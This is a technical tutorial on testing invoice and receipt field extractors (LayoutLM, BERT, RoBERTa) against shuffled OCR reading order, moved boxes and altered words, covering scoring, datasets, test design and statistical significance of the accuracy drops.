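# Testing document field extractors against changes in OCR order and page layout

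## From a scanned invoice to extracted fields

Document field extraction means finding particular items in a business document, such as the total on a receipt or the number of an invoice, and storing them in a structured form. Each item is a *field*, the content to extract ("4711") is its *value*, and the printed label for it ("Invoice No.") is its *key*. Every word outside the values, including the keys, is a *background word*. For a long time, companies copied values by hand or wrote separate rules for each supplier's layout. Since about 2019, researchers have mostly trained transformers, which are neural networks that compute a representation of each word from all the other words in the input.

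Most of these models depend on optical character recognition (OCR), which turns the page image into words and their positions. Two OCR engines may return the same words in different orders, and a supplier may redesign its invoices. In both cases the model's input changes, but the correct answer stays the same or is easy to work out. A perturbation test makes such changes deliberately and measures how much accuracy the extractor loses.

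### Words, boxes and reading order

*Post-OCR parsing* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2019) divides the work into four steps: OCR, serialisation (putting the words in order), tagging, and assembling the final values. An invented invoice illustrates these steps. It reads "Acme Ltd / Invoice No. 4711 / Date 03/02/21 / Tax 7.00 / Total 107.00", with the keys on the left of the page and their values on the right. For each word, the OCR engine returns the text and a *word box*, the rectangle around it. The boxes below are given as left, top, right and bottom edges, on a scale from 0 to 1000 measured from the top left corner of the page.

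| 1D position | Word | Word box | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acme | 80, 60, 190, 90 | B-COMPANY |
| 2 | Ltd | 200, 60, 260, 90 | I-COMPANY |
| 3 | Invoice | 80, 160, 200, 185 | O |
| 4 | No. | 210, 160, 260, 185 | O |
| 5 | 4711 | 600, 160, 680, 185 | B-NUMBER |
| 6 | Date | 80, 220, 150, 245 | O |
| 7 | 03/02/21 | 600, 220, 730, 245 | B-DATE |
| 8 | Tax | 80, 700, 135, 725 | O |
| 9 | 7.00 | 600, 700, 670, 725 | B-TAX |
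| 10 | Total | 80, 760, 160, 785 | O |
| 11 | 107.00 | 600, 760, 700, 785 | B-TOTAL |

The first column, the *1D position*, is the word's index in the model's input sequence, which the serialiser determines. Hwang and colleagues sort the pieces of text from top to bottom and then from left to right, treating pieces at nearly the same height as one line. Without this tolerance, a slight tilt in the scan that raises the right-hand column three units above the left would put "4711" before "Invoice".

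Other failures are harder to repair. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *BROS*, point out that good OCR tools are available off the shelf but a general-purpose serialiser is not, and that pages with several columns or tables often have no obvious order. A serialiser that reads the toy invoice as a two-column page would produce "Acme Ltd Invoice No. Date Tax Total 4711 03/02/21 7.00 107.00". The words and boxes are all still correct, but the keys now come before all the values.

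### What the transformer receives

A transformer takes in each word as a vector, a list of numbers called an embedding. (More exactly, it splits rare words into smaller pieces, or tokens, and each piece keeps the box of its word.) The architecture ignores the order of these vectors. *LAMBERT* (Garncarek, Powalski and colleagues, 2020) explains that the vectors themselves must therefore encode the order, so the input for the word at position *i* is the sum of an embedding for the word and an embedding for *i*. BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used language models trained on plain text, work this way and have no input for where a word is on the page.

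LayoutLM, which Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *LayoutLM*, built on BERT, adds the box, or *2D position*. The model has one table of learned vectors for horizontal coordinates, X, and one for vertical coordinates, Y. It looks up the left and right edges in X and the top and bottom edges in Y. With W for the table of words and P for the table of 1D positions, the input for the invoice number is

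input("4711") = W["4711"] + P[5] + X[600] + Y[160] + X[680] + Y[185]

For BERT, the sum in effect ends after P[5]. When the serialiser reads the toy invoice by columns, "Total" has position 7 and "107.00" has position 11, and nothing in BERT's input indicates that the two share a line. In LayoutLM's input, both words still have the terms Y[760] and Y[785]. Controlled tests are possible because shuffling the words changes only the P terms, and moving a box changes only the X and Y terms.

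Xu and colleagues pre-train LayoutLM on more than 11 million scanned pages before fine-tuning it on labelled documents. They hide some of the words but keep their bounding boxes, and train the model to predict the missing words. This teaches it which kinds of text tend to appear in which parts of a page.

Later models extend the input in two main ways. Some add the page image, which shows fonts, lines and shading. LayoutLM had an optional image embedding, and LayoutLMv2 and LayoutLMv3 made visual features a regular part of pre-training. Others assign one box to a whole *segment*, a group of words that is usually a line or block. LayoutLMv3 uses segment-level positions, according to *Document AI* (2023), so "Acme" and "Ltd" would both receive the box 80, 60, 260, 90, and only the 1D position would indicate which comes first. (Some models also encode the distance between two boxes instead of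 their absolute coordinates.) Donut, the model introduced in *OCR-free Document Understanding Transformer* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2021), removes the OCR step, partly because OCR errors otherwise carry over into every later step. It generates the fields as text directly from the page image.

### From labels to values

The transformer returns one vector per word, and a small classifier turns each vector into scores for the possible labels. In the simplest arrangement, the labels are the fields plus one for background. Xue, Gao and colleagues (2021) use this arrangement in *Robustness Evaluation of Transformer-based Form Field Extractors via Form Attacks*. They give each word its highest-scoring label and then, for each field, keep only the word with the best score, if that score exceeds 0.1. For fields that often contain several words, such as company and address, they keep all words above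 the threshold and group those that are close together.

The more common arrangement is BIO tagging, shown in the last column of the table. B marks the first word of a value, I marks each later word in it, and O marks words outside every value. The scheme is older than document transformers. *Text Chunking using Transformation-Based Learning* used it to divide sentences into phrases, with B only where one phrase directly followed another; extractors now put B at the start of every value. Xu and colleagues use a variant with extra tags for the last word of a value and for single-word values.

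To recover a value, a decoder reads the tags in sequence and joins each B word to the I words after it. This works only if the value's words are adjacent and in the right order. If the serialiser returns "Ltd Acme", tagging "Ltd" as B and "Acme" as I gives "Ltd Acme", while tagging "Acme" as B gives only "Acme". No assignment of tags yields "Acme Ltd", however good the model is. *Reading Order Matters* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) shows the same problem on a real form with the neighbouring column headings "NAME OF ACCOUNT" and "# OF STORES SUPPLIED". The second heading runs over two lines, and an OCR engine would return "# OF STORES", then "NAME OF ACCOUNT", then "SUPPLIED", so the last word follows the wrong heading.

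Some decoders can join the words of a field even when words from other fields separate them. In a receipt example from Hwang and colleagues, the quantity and two prices come between "volcano" and "iced coffee" in the item name. Their decoder can still join the three words because it handles one field at a time and treats the tags of all other fields as O. However, it cannot correct words that are in the wrong order. Neither problem affects single-word values such as "4711", because their tags remain valid in any order.

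Post-processing often does more than join words. Garncarek and colleagues convert dates and amounts to a standard format ("July, 15th 2013" becomes "2013-07-15"), add up the scores of repeated values, and return the candidate with the highest sum. A total that appears twice on a page therefore gets an advantage from post-processing, not from the transformer.

### Scoring the output

Suppose the classifier confuses the two amounts on the toy invoice. It gives "7.00" a score of 0.50 for total and 0.40 for tax, and it gives "107.00" a score of 0.45 for total, more than for any other label. Under the rule of Xue and colleagues, both words are candidates for the total, and the one with the higher score is selected. The extractor returns "Acme Ltd", "4711" and "03/02/21" correctly, but it returns "7.00" as the total and no tax.

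*Precision* is the share of returned values that are correct, here 3 of 4, or 75%. *Recall* is the share of the values on the page that the extractor found, here 3 of 5, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, on a scale from 0 to 100:

F1 = 2 × 75 × 60 / (75 + 60) = 66.7

The wrong total lowers the score more than the missing tax does, because it counts against precision as a false answer and against recall as a value not found. The score also depends on the averaging method. Xue and colleagues compute F1 separately for each field and take the mean. On this invoice, three fields would score 100 and two would score 0, for an average of 60.

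Definitions of a correct extraction also vary. Kim and colleagues note that under exact matching, one missing character makes the whole field wrong. Word-level F1 is more lenient. An extractor that returned "Acme" instead of "Acme Ltd" but got everything else right would find 5 of the 6 value words and add no wrong ones, for a word-level F1 of 90.9. Its score would be 80 if whole values were counted instead. Zhang and colleagues prefer to count whole values because users need the complete entry.

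### Three public datasets

Real invoices contain confidential data, so much of the published work relies on three small public collections.

SROIE is a dataset of scanned Malaysian receipts from a 2019 competition, described in *ICDAR2019 Competition on Scanned Receipt OCR and Information Extraction* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2021). It has four fields: company, date, address and total. The usual split is 626 receipts for training and 347 for testing, though *Improving Information Extraction on Business Documents with Specific Pre-Training Tasks* (2023) notes that most of the test layouts also occur in the training set.

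The CORD dataset (Park, Shin and colleagues, 2019) consists of Indonesian receipts from shops and restaurants. Of these, 1,000 are public (800 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing). Its 30 labels cover menu items, prices, subtotals and totals, but the public version omits store and payment details for legal reasons.

*FUNSD* (Jaume, Ekenel and Thiran, 2019) is a dataset of 199 noisy scanned forms from the archives of US tobacco companies, with 149 for training and 50 for testing. It labels text as question, answer, header or other, rather than by a fixed set of fields. For example, "Registration No." is a question and "533" is its answer. According to *AutoFormBench* (2026), FUNSD's evaluation protocol has been widely adopted.

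The boxes help much more on some of these collections than on others. On FUNSD, Xu and colleagues measured a word-level F1 of 66.5 for RoBERTa and 78.7 for a LayoutLM of similar size without image features. On SROIE, where they required an exact match, the scores were 91.1 and 94.4. Part of each gap could come from LayoutLM's pre-training on scanned documents, which RoBERTa lacked. Garncarek and colleagues controlled for this by training RoBERTa further on business documents, without boxes. It then scored 94.3 on their version of SROIE, slightly above the 94.0 they measured for LayoutLM, and 92.0 on CORD, against LayoutLM's 93.8. The boxes probably add little on receipts because a receipt is close to a single column of text, so the order of the words already indicates roughly where each one is. Invoices are less orderly, and on 338 real ones Xue and colleagues obtained an exact-match F1 of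 57.8 with BERT, 61.1 with RoBERTa and 70.0 with LayoutLM.

### Shortcuts

If two inputs carry the same information, a model can score highly using either, and the score does not show which one it uses. The model may then fail on data where the inputs no longer agree. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a *shortcut* in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* as a decision rule that performs well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. They trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind but fell to random guessing when the positions changed. It had learned to use position instead of shape, and both rules fit the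 training data equally well.

Xue and colleagues describe a spatial case of this kind in SROIE, where the company name is always at the very top of the receipt. An extractor that returned the first line would score very well on this dataset but fail on a receipt with the shop's name at the bottom. Their lexical case concerns dates. If someone collects all the training invoices in 2021, the invoice dates will tend to fall in that year, and a model may learn to look for a date ending in "21". That rule finds "03/02/21" on the toy invoice but fails on invoices dated 2022. The winning entry in the SROIE competition scored an F1 of 90.5 using regular expressions (hand-written text patterns) and a word list from the training receipts to correct its results, which suggests that surface patterns can be enough to score well on such data.

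An extractor can reasonably depend on particular inputs. It should use the key "Total" to find the total, and it can also use position, since Xu and colleagues observe that a value is usually to the right of its key or below it. It can sensibly look for a company name at the top of the page if all the documents it will process have a letterhead. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", so a tester has to decide which regularities will hold in use before calling any of them a shortcut.

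On the toy invoice, at least four cues identify "107.00" as the total. The word "Total" is to its left, no other amount is lower on the page, it comes last in the reading order, and it is the largest amount. An extractor could use any one of these cues to extract the total correctly. Which cues does a trained model depend on, and should it depend on them?

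## Designing a perturbation test for a field extractor

A tester can find out which cues a trained extractor depends on by disturbing one cue at a time and counting how many more values the extractor gets wrong. Xue and colleagues at Salesforce built a framework of this kind for form fields, released it in 2021, and published it in 2023 at ICDAR, a conference on document analysis. Their choices, and the different choices other researchers made, cover most of the decisions a tester faces.

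### Fourteen transformations

Xue and colleagues train an extractor on unaltered forms, then compare its F1 on the test forms before and after each transformation. Six of the transformations change the boxes and the order that an OCR engine returns, six change background words ("BG" in the names), and two change the values.

| Transformation | What it imitates | Extent of the change |
|---|---|---|
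| Center Shift | Word boxes in slightly wrong places | Moves boxes by random amounts |
| Box Stretch | Boxes that are too tight or too loose | Changes box sizes at random |
| Margin Pad | A scan with wider margins | Changes the coordinates of every word |
| Global Shuffle | An OCR engine with a different reading order | Puts all words in random order |
| Neighbor Shuffle | Order errors close to the values | Reorders only the words near values |
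| Non-neighbor Shuffle | Order errors elsewhere on the page | Reorders only the other words |
| BG Drop | Words that the OCR engine missed | Deletes background words at random, at a rate of 0.13 |
| Neighbor BG Drop | Missed words close to the values | Deletes background words near values |
| Key Drop | Missed or unprinted keys | Deletes the annotated keys |
| BG Typo | Misread characters | Adds random typos to background words |
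| BG Synonyms | Vendors that use different wording | Replaces background words with dictionary synonyms |
| BG Adversarial | Pages with many other dates and amounts | Adds words of the same data type as the values |
| Value Text Augment | Values absent from the training data | Replaces values with random ones of the same type, except total amount and amount due |
| Value Location Augment | A vendor with a different layout | Exchanges the places of key-value pairs, moving more than 75% of them |

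The last transformation needs keys, which most values on receipts lack. So Xue and colleagues wrote a separate version for receipts, which moves the company name and address to the bottom and shifts everything else up.

### Data and clean scores

The invoices are real and come from an internal collection, with 158 for training, 348 for validation and 338 for testing. No vendor appears in more than one set. This matters because a vendor tends to print all its invoices from one template. An extractor that had already seen a vendor's invoices could have learned where that vendor puts the total, and its clean score would be misleadingly high. The extractor must find seven fields, including the total amount, the amount due and the total tax.

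The group made its own split of the SROIE receipts, with 237 for training, 76 for validation and 74 for testing. The total is 387 receipts, compared with 973 in the usual split.

Under exact matching, LayoutLM scores 70.0 on the unaltered invoices (precision 70.9, recall 69.3) and 80.9 on the receipts (precision 81.8, recall 80.1). BERT scores 74.3 on the receipts and RoBERTa scores 75.9. Xu and colleagues reported 94.4 for LayoutLM on the usual SROIE split, and the smaller training set probably explains part of the gap.

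An extractor can only lose answers that it had right, so its clean score limits what a perturbation test can reveal. With a clean score of 70, a large share of the invoice fields is wrong before any change, and the test yields little information about those. The size of a drop can also be misread. Xue and colleagues, for example, write their drops with a percent sign but mean points. When replacing the values takes LayoutLM from 70.0 to 54.5, they report a drop of 15.5%, although the model has lost 22% of its original score.

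### Changing the image or the OCR output

Many OCR errors start with the image, so one option is to distort the image and rerun the whole pipeline. Nakada and Tanaka (2025), in *Robustness of Structured Data Extraction from Perspectively Distorted Documents*, did this for receipts photographed at an angle. Such a distortion generally has eight free parameters, far too many to test in every combination. In about 96% of the 200 receipt photographs they examined, though, the paper was roughly a rectangle or an isosceles trapezoid. These shapes can be described by just the angle of rotation and the ratio of the lower edge's length to the upper edge's. Using 19 angles and 9 ratios, they made 1,710 test images from ten receipts. Gemini-1.5-pro, a model that reads the image directly, still recognised shop names and dates almost perfectly. It did much worse on amounts at intermediate angles, apparently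 because it matched them with the wrong keys.

Distorting the image is realistic, and it is the obvious choice for models without an OCR step. With an OCR-based extractor, the serious drawback is that tilting a page can change the words, the boxes and the reading order at once, so a fall in F1 does not show which change caused it.

Another option is to leave the image unchanged and compare real OCR engines. Anvari (2026), in *From Pixels to Pairs*, gave five language models the annotated text of forms and receipts, then the output of three engines for the same pages, and kept the models, prompts and scoring fixed. The errors resemble those that Xue and colleagues imitate. On one form, PaddleOCR, one of the engines, missed the key "TA #". On one receipt it read the date 7/6/2016 as "7/0z018", which the language model turned into a plausible but wrong 7/02/2018. On another receipt it put the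 first price before the first item, so each name was followed by the next item's price, and three items got wrong values.

This kind of comparison measures how much accuracy someone using PaddleOCR would lose, but it doesn't separate the effect of misread characters from the effect of changed order. It also shows that the tester has to choose what counts as "clean" input. On FUNSD, Anvari had to order the annotated text with a fixed geometric rule. Four of the five models recovered more keys from PaddleOCR's text than from this reference text, though all five got fewer values exactly right with PaddleOCR's text. A tester should therefore state where the clean words and their order come from.

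Xue and colleagues change the OCR output directly, which is somewhat less realistic but gives the tester more control. Shuffling a page leaves every word with the same text, box and label, and the tester doesn't have to run the OCR engine again. The two approaches also work well together, since a tester can collect errors from the engines in use and then imitate them one at a time, at roughly the rate at which they occur.

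If an extractor also takes the page image, moving a word's box without moving the printed word gives the model contradictory evidence about the word's position. Nguyen Tien and Le (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*, therefore run one set of tests in which the word's pixels stay in place and another in which they move with the box.

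### Changing only the test set, or the training set too

Xue and colleagues change only the test forms. Because the extractor was trained on normal pages, the drop in performance measures how much it depends on the disturbed cue. The drop does not show whether the extractor could have learned to work without that cue.

Suppose an extractor scores 90 on clean pages and 60 when the words on the test pages are in random order. A second copy, trained and tested on shuffled pages, scores 85. The words and boxes evidently contain enough information for a score of 85, and the first extractor had not learned to extract fields without relying on word order. If the second copy had also scored 60, the shuffle would more likely have removed information that this type of model cannot get from anywhere else.

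Which version to run depends on the decision the test will inform. A company about to switch OCR engines should change only the test set, because it needs to know how its existing extractor will behave. It also has to do all its tuning, including choosing any score threshold, on unaltered validation forms, or the extractor will be partly adapted to the perturbation. Someone choosing between model designs learns more from changing both the training and test sets, but needs a new training run for every transformation.

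### Random or worst-case changes

Xue and colleagues make most of their changes at random, without using the model, although they call them attacks. A worst-case test searches for the change that lowers the model's score the most within some limit. Nguyen Tien and Le compared random and worst-case shifts of line boxes on FUNSD, with the same limit on how far a box could move. Random shifts lowered LayoutLMv3's score by 7.9 points, and shifts computed from the model's gradients lowered it by 13.3.

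Random changes are the natural choice for imitating OCR errors, since those errors are not deliberate. Worst-case changes are relevant when somebody might be trying to make the extractor fail, such as a supplier who wants an inflated invoice to pass an automatic check. But the supplier controls the printed page and usually not the boxes that the OCR engine draws around the words, so the most damaging set of boxes may be one that no printed page would produce.

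### Keeping the correct answer valid

The tester still has to know the right answer after every change. When words are shuffled, each word keeps its label, but "Acme" can be separated from "Ltd", and many decoders cannot rejoin them. Shuffling whole values as units avoids this.

Deleting a key doesn't change the correct answer, but it may remove too much of the evidence for it. On the toy invoice, "03/02/21" is still recognisable as a date without the word "Date", but without "Invoice No." a person could only guess that "4711" is the invoice number. A drop in accuracy after a deletion like the second is not evidence that the model was badly trained.

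Replacing a key with a synonym can produce one that a real document wouldn't use. Xue and colleagues take their synonyms from WordNet, a general English dictionary database, which lists "appointment" and "escort" as synonyms for "date". Neither would appear as a key on an invoice. Added distractors can make the correct answer ambiguous. A second date at the foot of the page is a fair test, but a second date right beside the key "Date" gives the page two defensible answers, and the scorer accepts only one.

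New values have to fit the rest of the page. Xue and colleagues leave the total amount and the amount due unchanged because other figures on the invoice may add up to them. They replace the tax with a random amount between 0 and 15% of the total, which on the toy invoice allows anything up to 16.05. But if the invoice also printed a subtotal of 100.00, a new tax of 12.84 would contradict it, and an extractor that checked the arithmetic could reasonably reject the labelled answer. For receipts, they keep the total and replace a company name or address only when the random generator produces one with the same number of words, so that the layout stays intact. This changes about 69% of the company names and 31% of the addresses, so the drop in F1 understates the effect of replacing them all.

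The same concern for layout limits which key-value pairs can swap places. Two pairs can swap only if their keys have the same number of words and their values also have the same number of words. On the toy invoice, "Date 03/02/21", "Tax 7.00" and "Total 107.00" can therefore swap with one another, but "Invoice No. 4711" must stay in place because its key has two words.

These tests need annotated boxes for both keys and values. A program that deletes background words may delete an answer if the values have no boxes, and it needs the key boxes to remove keys or move them together with their values. Public datasets only partly meet this need. SROIE gives answers as text strings, so if a receipt shows the total three times, the string does not identify which occurrence is the value. FUNSD links questions to answers, but Anvari found that three of its 50 test forms contain no usable pair. Xue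 and colleagues annotated all their forms themselves.

### Matching the strength of different changes

If deleting the words near values lowers F1 more than deleting words at random, the result means little when the first deletion removed 30 words per page and the second only five. Xue and colleagues set the rate of random deletion to 0.13 so that it removes about as many words as deleting the neighbours does. On a page with 200 background words, of which 26 are close to a value, both would remove about 26 words. The difference between the two scores then reflects where the deleted words were. Key Drop removes fewer than half as many words as Neighbor BG Drop but does about as much damage, so the unequal counts in that comparison strengthen the conclusion that keys matter.

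Counting words works for deletions. Boxes need another measure, and Nguyen Tien and Le use intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the old box and the new one divided by the area they cover together. They set minimum values of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.6. For text they replace 10% of the characters and allow no insertions or deletions, so that every word keeps its position in the input. Even a single IoU limit does not treat all moves alike. The box of "Total" on the toy invoice is 80 units wide and 25 high, and shifting it sideways by *s* units gives

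IoU = (80 − *s*) / (80 + *s*)

A minimum of 0.6 allows a sideways shift of up to 20 units. The same calculation with the height gives a vertical limit of only about 6 units.

There is no natural way to compare moving a box 20 units with removing 13% of a page's words, so a ranking of the 14 transformations by damage partly reflects the settings chosen for each. Testing each transformation at several strengths helps, because the resulting curve shows whether an extractor fails gradually or all at once. *RoDLA* (2024), a benchmark for models that detect the parts of a page, uses three levels for each image distortion. It also rates the strength of a distortion by combining measures of image quality with the loss in model performance, but this method has no obvious counterpart for reading order.

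Combining changes can reveal a dependence that a single change conceals. Xue and colleagues ran all 91 pairs and 364 triples of their transformations on the invoices. Margin Pad does little harm alone, but when they added it to Global Shuffle and Value Text Augment, F1 fell to 30.8, one of the five lowest scores among the triples. Each of those two lowers F1 by about 15 points alone, so the score would be near 40 if their effects simply added. Their explanation is that the model can still use the text and its order when only the coordinates change, but has no intact cue when all three change. Key Drop, Neighbor BG Drop and Neighbor Shuffle mostly disturb the same words, and combining them gives an F1 of 58.1, only slightly below the 59.1 for Key Drop alone.

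### Is the drop larger than the noise?

A different sample of test invoices would have given a somewhat different score. For answers that are either right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the share correct, *p*, over *n* answers as

SE = √( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* )

The invoice test set has at most 338 × 7 = 2,366 field instances, because some invoices may lack some of the seven fields. At 70% correct, the standard error is 0.9 points. The receipts have at most 74 × 4 = 296 instances, and at 80% correct, the standard error is 2.3 points. If the clean and perturbed scores came from separate samples, a drop would have to exceed about 2.6 points on the invoices, or 6.5 on the receipts, to be significant at the 5% level. Replacing the values on receipts lowered LayoutLM's score by 6.5 points, from 80.9 to 74.4, which is right at that limit.

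These figures are only a rough guide. They are too pessimistic in one respect, because both scores come from the same documents. Most fields are right both times or wrong both times, and only those that change contribute to the difference. Suppose that of the 296 receipt fields, 25 go from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right. The drop is 19/296, or 6.4 points. Miller's formula for paired scores then reduces to

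SE = √( 25 + 6 − 19²/296 ) / 296 = 0.018

With a standard error of 1.8 points, the 95% interval runs from 2.8 to 10.0, so the drop is clearly real. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the noise further. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of 4 points for a paired comparison and 1 to 2 points when the tester also averages several predictions. The equivalent in a perturbation test is to average over several random shuffles of each page.

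In another respect the guide is too optimistic, because fields on the same page tend to fail together, for example when the layout is unfamiliar. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test with many questions about each passage. In the extreme case, where all the fields of a document are right or wrong together, each document counts as a single observation, and the standard errors of the clean scores would be 2.5 points for the invoices and 4.6 for the receipts. If a test set contains several invoices from each vendor, it may be better to group the fields by vendor than by document. There are also only 74 receipts, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual normal approximation tends to give error bars that are too small when there are fewer than a few hundred data points.

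F1 also differs from a simple share of right answers because its denominator depends on how many answers the extractor gives. With *d* correct answers, *b* false ones and *S* values to find, F1 equals 2*d* / (*b* + *d* + *S*). *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis* (Hsu, Liu and Shyr, 2026) derives intervals and sample sizes for F1 assuming that *b* and *d* are independent. A field extractor violates this assumption, since a single wrong total affects both. The paper's method for comparing two scores also assumes independent predictions, so it can't be used to compare the same model before and after a change. *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores* (Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021) covers averaging F1 over several classes, which is closer to the mean over fields that Xue and colleagues report.

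Resampling whole documents is simpler and takes care of the pairing, the grouping and the shape of F1 together:

1. Store the clean and the perturbed output for every test document.
2. Draw as many documents as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, keeping both outputs of each.
3. Compute the two F1 scores on this sample and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval for the drop.

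With very few documents even this interval can be too narrow, so a borderline result on 74 receipts calls for more receipts.

Testing many transformations also raises the chance of a false positive. If none of 14 transformations had any real effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 51% chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, can resample in whole groups and includes two standard corrections for multiple comparisons. Drops of 10 or 15 points on the invoices would remain significant after any such correction, but a difference of one or two points between two mild transformations might not.

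These calculations do not account for noise from training. Two extractors trained on the same 158 invoices with different random seeds may rely on different cues, and measuring how much their drops differ requires repeated training. Xue and colleagues do not report how much results vary across seeds, so their results are stronger evidence about the particular models they trained than about LayoutLM in general.

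### What limits the design

The small training set contains few layouts and a narrow range of dates and numbers, which makes a model more likely to learn shortcuts. An extractor trained on tens of thousands of invoices might lose much less performance under the same transformations. Outsiders cannot repeat the invoice tests because the collection is private. The receipts are public, but Xue and colleagues report only three transformations on them (Global Shuffle, Value Text Augment and the special version of Value Location Augment). Their evidence for the other 11 comes entirely from the private invoices.

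The three models date from 2018 and 2019. The 2023 ICDAR version cites several later models, including the document transformers BROS, Donut and DocFormer, none of which the 2021 version mentions. Its abstract still gives the same main results, drops of about 15, 15 and 10 points, which match the LayoutLM scores from 2021. The abstract also states that code will be available, but it seems never to have been publicly released. Anyone who wants to use the 14 transformations has to reimplement them, although the typo generator, WordNet and Faker, which supplies the random values, are freely available.

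## Changing the order in which words are read

A shuffle changes the order of the words but not their text or boxes. If F1 falls, the cause is either the transformer, which receives different 1D positions, or the decoder, which has to join words that are out of order.

### Three shuffles

Xue and colleagues test three shuffles. Global Shuffle reorders all the words on the page, Neighbor Shuffle reorders only the words near the values, and Non-neighbor Shuffle reorders only the words that are neither values nor near one.

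The toy invoice is too short to illustrate all three, because each of its background words is next to a value. The sequences below therefore add the line "Payment within thirty days please" between the date and the tax. Here a background word counts as a neighbour if it comes directly before or after a value.

| Order | One possible sequence |
|---|---|
| Original | Acme Ltd Invoice No. 4711 Date 03/02/21 Payment within thirty days please Tax 7.00 Total 107.00 |
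| Global Shuffle | Total 03/02/21 please Ltd 7.00 No. within Tax 4711 Payment Acme days 107.00 Date thirty Invoice |
| Neighbor Shuffle | Acme Ltd Invoice Date 4711 No. 03/02/21 Payment within thirty days please Total 7.00 Tax 107.00 |
| Non-neighbor Shuffle | Acme Ltd Invoice No. 4711 Date 03/02/21 Payment please days within thirty Tax 7.00 Total 107.00 |

In the Neighbor Shuffle example, each amount follows the wrong key in the sequence ("Total 7.00 Tax 107.00"). The boxes still show the correct pairs, since "Tax" and "7.00" both have their top edge at 700. BERT receives only the misleading sequence, while LayoutLM also receives the boxes.

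Xue and colleagues define neighbours partly by position on the page. They draw a *neighbour zone* around each value by expanding the width and height of the value's box at a rate of 0.02, keeping the same centre. A word is a neighbour if the IoU of its box and the zone is above 0.5. They also include two nearby words from the original reading order.

As written, the IoU rule never selects a word beside, above or below a value. The zone is centred on the value, so a word entirely to one side of the value covers less than half of the zone, and its IoU is below 0.5 whatever the expansion rate. Either the code measured overlap differently, for example as the share of the word's box inside the zone, or the only neighbours were the two words from the reading order. The difference matters when a key is printed above its value, because the key may come many words earlier in the reading order. Anyone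 who reimplements the test should state the rule and report how many words it selects.

The "original" order is not perfect either. Xue and colleagues took the words from a commercial OCR engine and used Tesseract, an open-source engine, to put them in order. In *LayoutReader*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) checked how well Tesseract orders lines of text on pages made from Word documents, whose files record the true order. On BLEU, which scores from 0 to 1 how many short runs of items match the correct sequence, Tesseract scored 0.75 and a commercial engine 0.85. *Modeling Layout Reading Order as Ordering Relations for Visually-rich Document Understanding* (2024) points out that some pages have no single correct sequence. A shuffle test thus compares random order with one engine's order.

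### Results on invoices

These are the exact-match F1 scores on the 338 test invoices:

| Model | Original order | Global Shuffle | Neighbor Shuffle | Non-neighbor Shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLM | 70.0 | 55.9 | 64.1 | 65.9 |
| BERT | 57.8 | 38.6 | 50.6 | 56.6 |
| RoBERTa | 61.1 | 36.4 | 55.9 | 58.7 |

After a global shuffle, BERT and RoBERTa have only an unordered collection of words. BERT loses 19.2 points and RoBERTa 24.7, though both still find a fair number of values, probably because a date or an amount is often recognisable from its form. LayoutLM loses 14.1 points, a fifth of its score. The boxes evidently make up for part of the missing order, since a key and its value still have coordinates on the same line. They don't make up for all of it, even though a person could put the words back in order from their positions on the page.

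The drops from the two partial shuffles add up to 10.0 points for LayoutLM, 8.4 for BERT and 7.6 for RoBERTa, much less than the drop from the global shuffle. This is probably because only the global shuffle moves a value far from its key. After Neighbor Shuffle, the key may be on the wrong side of the value but is usually still close by. For the two text-only models, this closeness seems to matter more than the exact order.

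Non-neighbor Shuffle lowers LayoutLM's score by 4.1 points, but BERT's by only 1.2 and RoBERTa's by 2.4. This result is harder to explain, because LayoutLM should depend less on order. Perhaps LayoutLM does worse because shuffling the background makes its 1D positions disagree with its boxes, when the two agreed throughout training. BERT doesn't use boxes, so it can't have this mismatch. However, the models differ by only two or three points, and with one training run per model, these differences may be noise.

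Under Global Shuffle, most of the correct answers LayoutLM loses are replaced by wrong answers rather than blanks. Its recall falls from 69.3 to 53.9 and its precision from 70.9 to 58.5. Per 100 values on the invoices, this means roughly 15 fewer correct answers and 10 more wrong ones. These counts are approximate because the published figures are averages over fields. For a company that pays invoices automatically, wrong answers are worse than missing ones.

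The decoder probably contributes little to these drops. The invoice fields are numbers, dates and amounts, and the extractor returns a single word for each, so the decoder has no words to put in order.

### Why two receipt fields fall to zero

On the SROIE receipts, Global Shuffle lowers LayoutLM's score from 80.9 to 42.2. The scores for the company and address fields both fall to 0. Xue and colleagues conclude that the model overfits to the input order, especially for these two fields, which are at the top of every receipt.

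Almost the entire drop comes from the zeros for company and address. Their clean scores were about 82 and 70, based on other figures in the paper. Because the overall F1 is the mean of four fields, these two zeros lower it by about 38 points. The average for the other two fields, date and total, falls only from about 86 to about 84, so LayoutLM hardly needs the reading order for them.

Unlike the other fields, company and address usually have values of several words. The extractor builds these values by grouping nearby words with the same label, but the paper does not fully specify how it orders the words within a group, or whether "nearby" refers to the page or to the sequence. If it joins them in input order, a global shuffle makes an exact match very unlikely, even when the transformer labels every word correctly. A four-word company name would come out in the right order about once in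 24 receipts, and a twelve-word address about once in 479 million.

The zeros may therefore be partly an artefact of scoring, and a comparison with the text-only models also suggests this. The boxes gave LayoutLM some protection against shuffling on invoices but none on receipts, where BERT lost 37.3 points and RoBERTa 37.1. LayoutLM still had boxes showing which words were at the top of the page, so if the transformer were the main problem, it should have lost less than the text-only models. A shared decoder that joins words in the wrong order would affect all three models equally.

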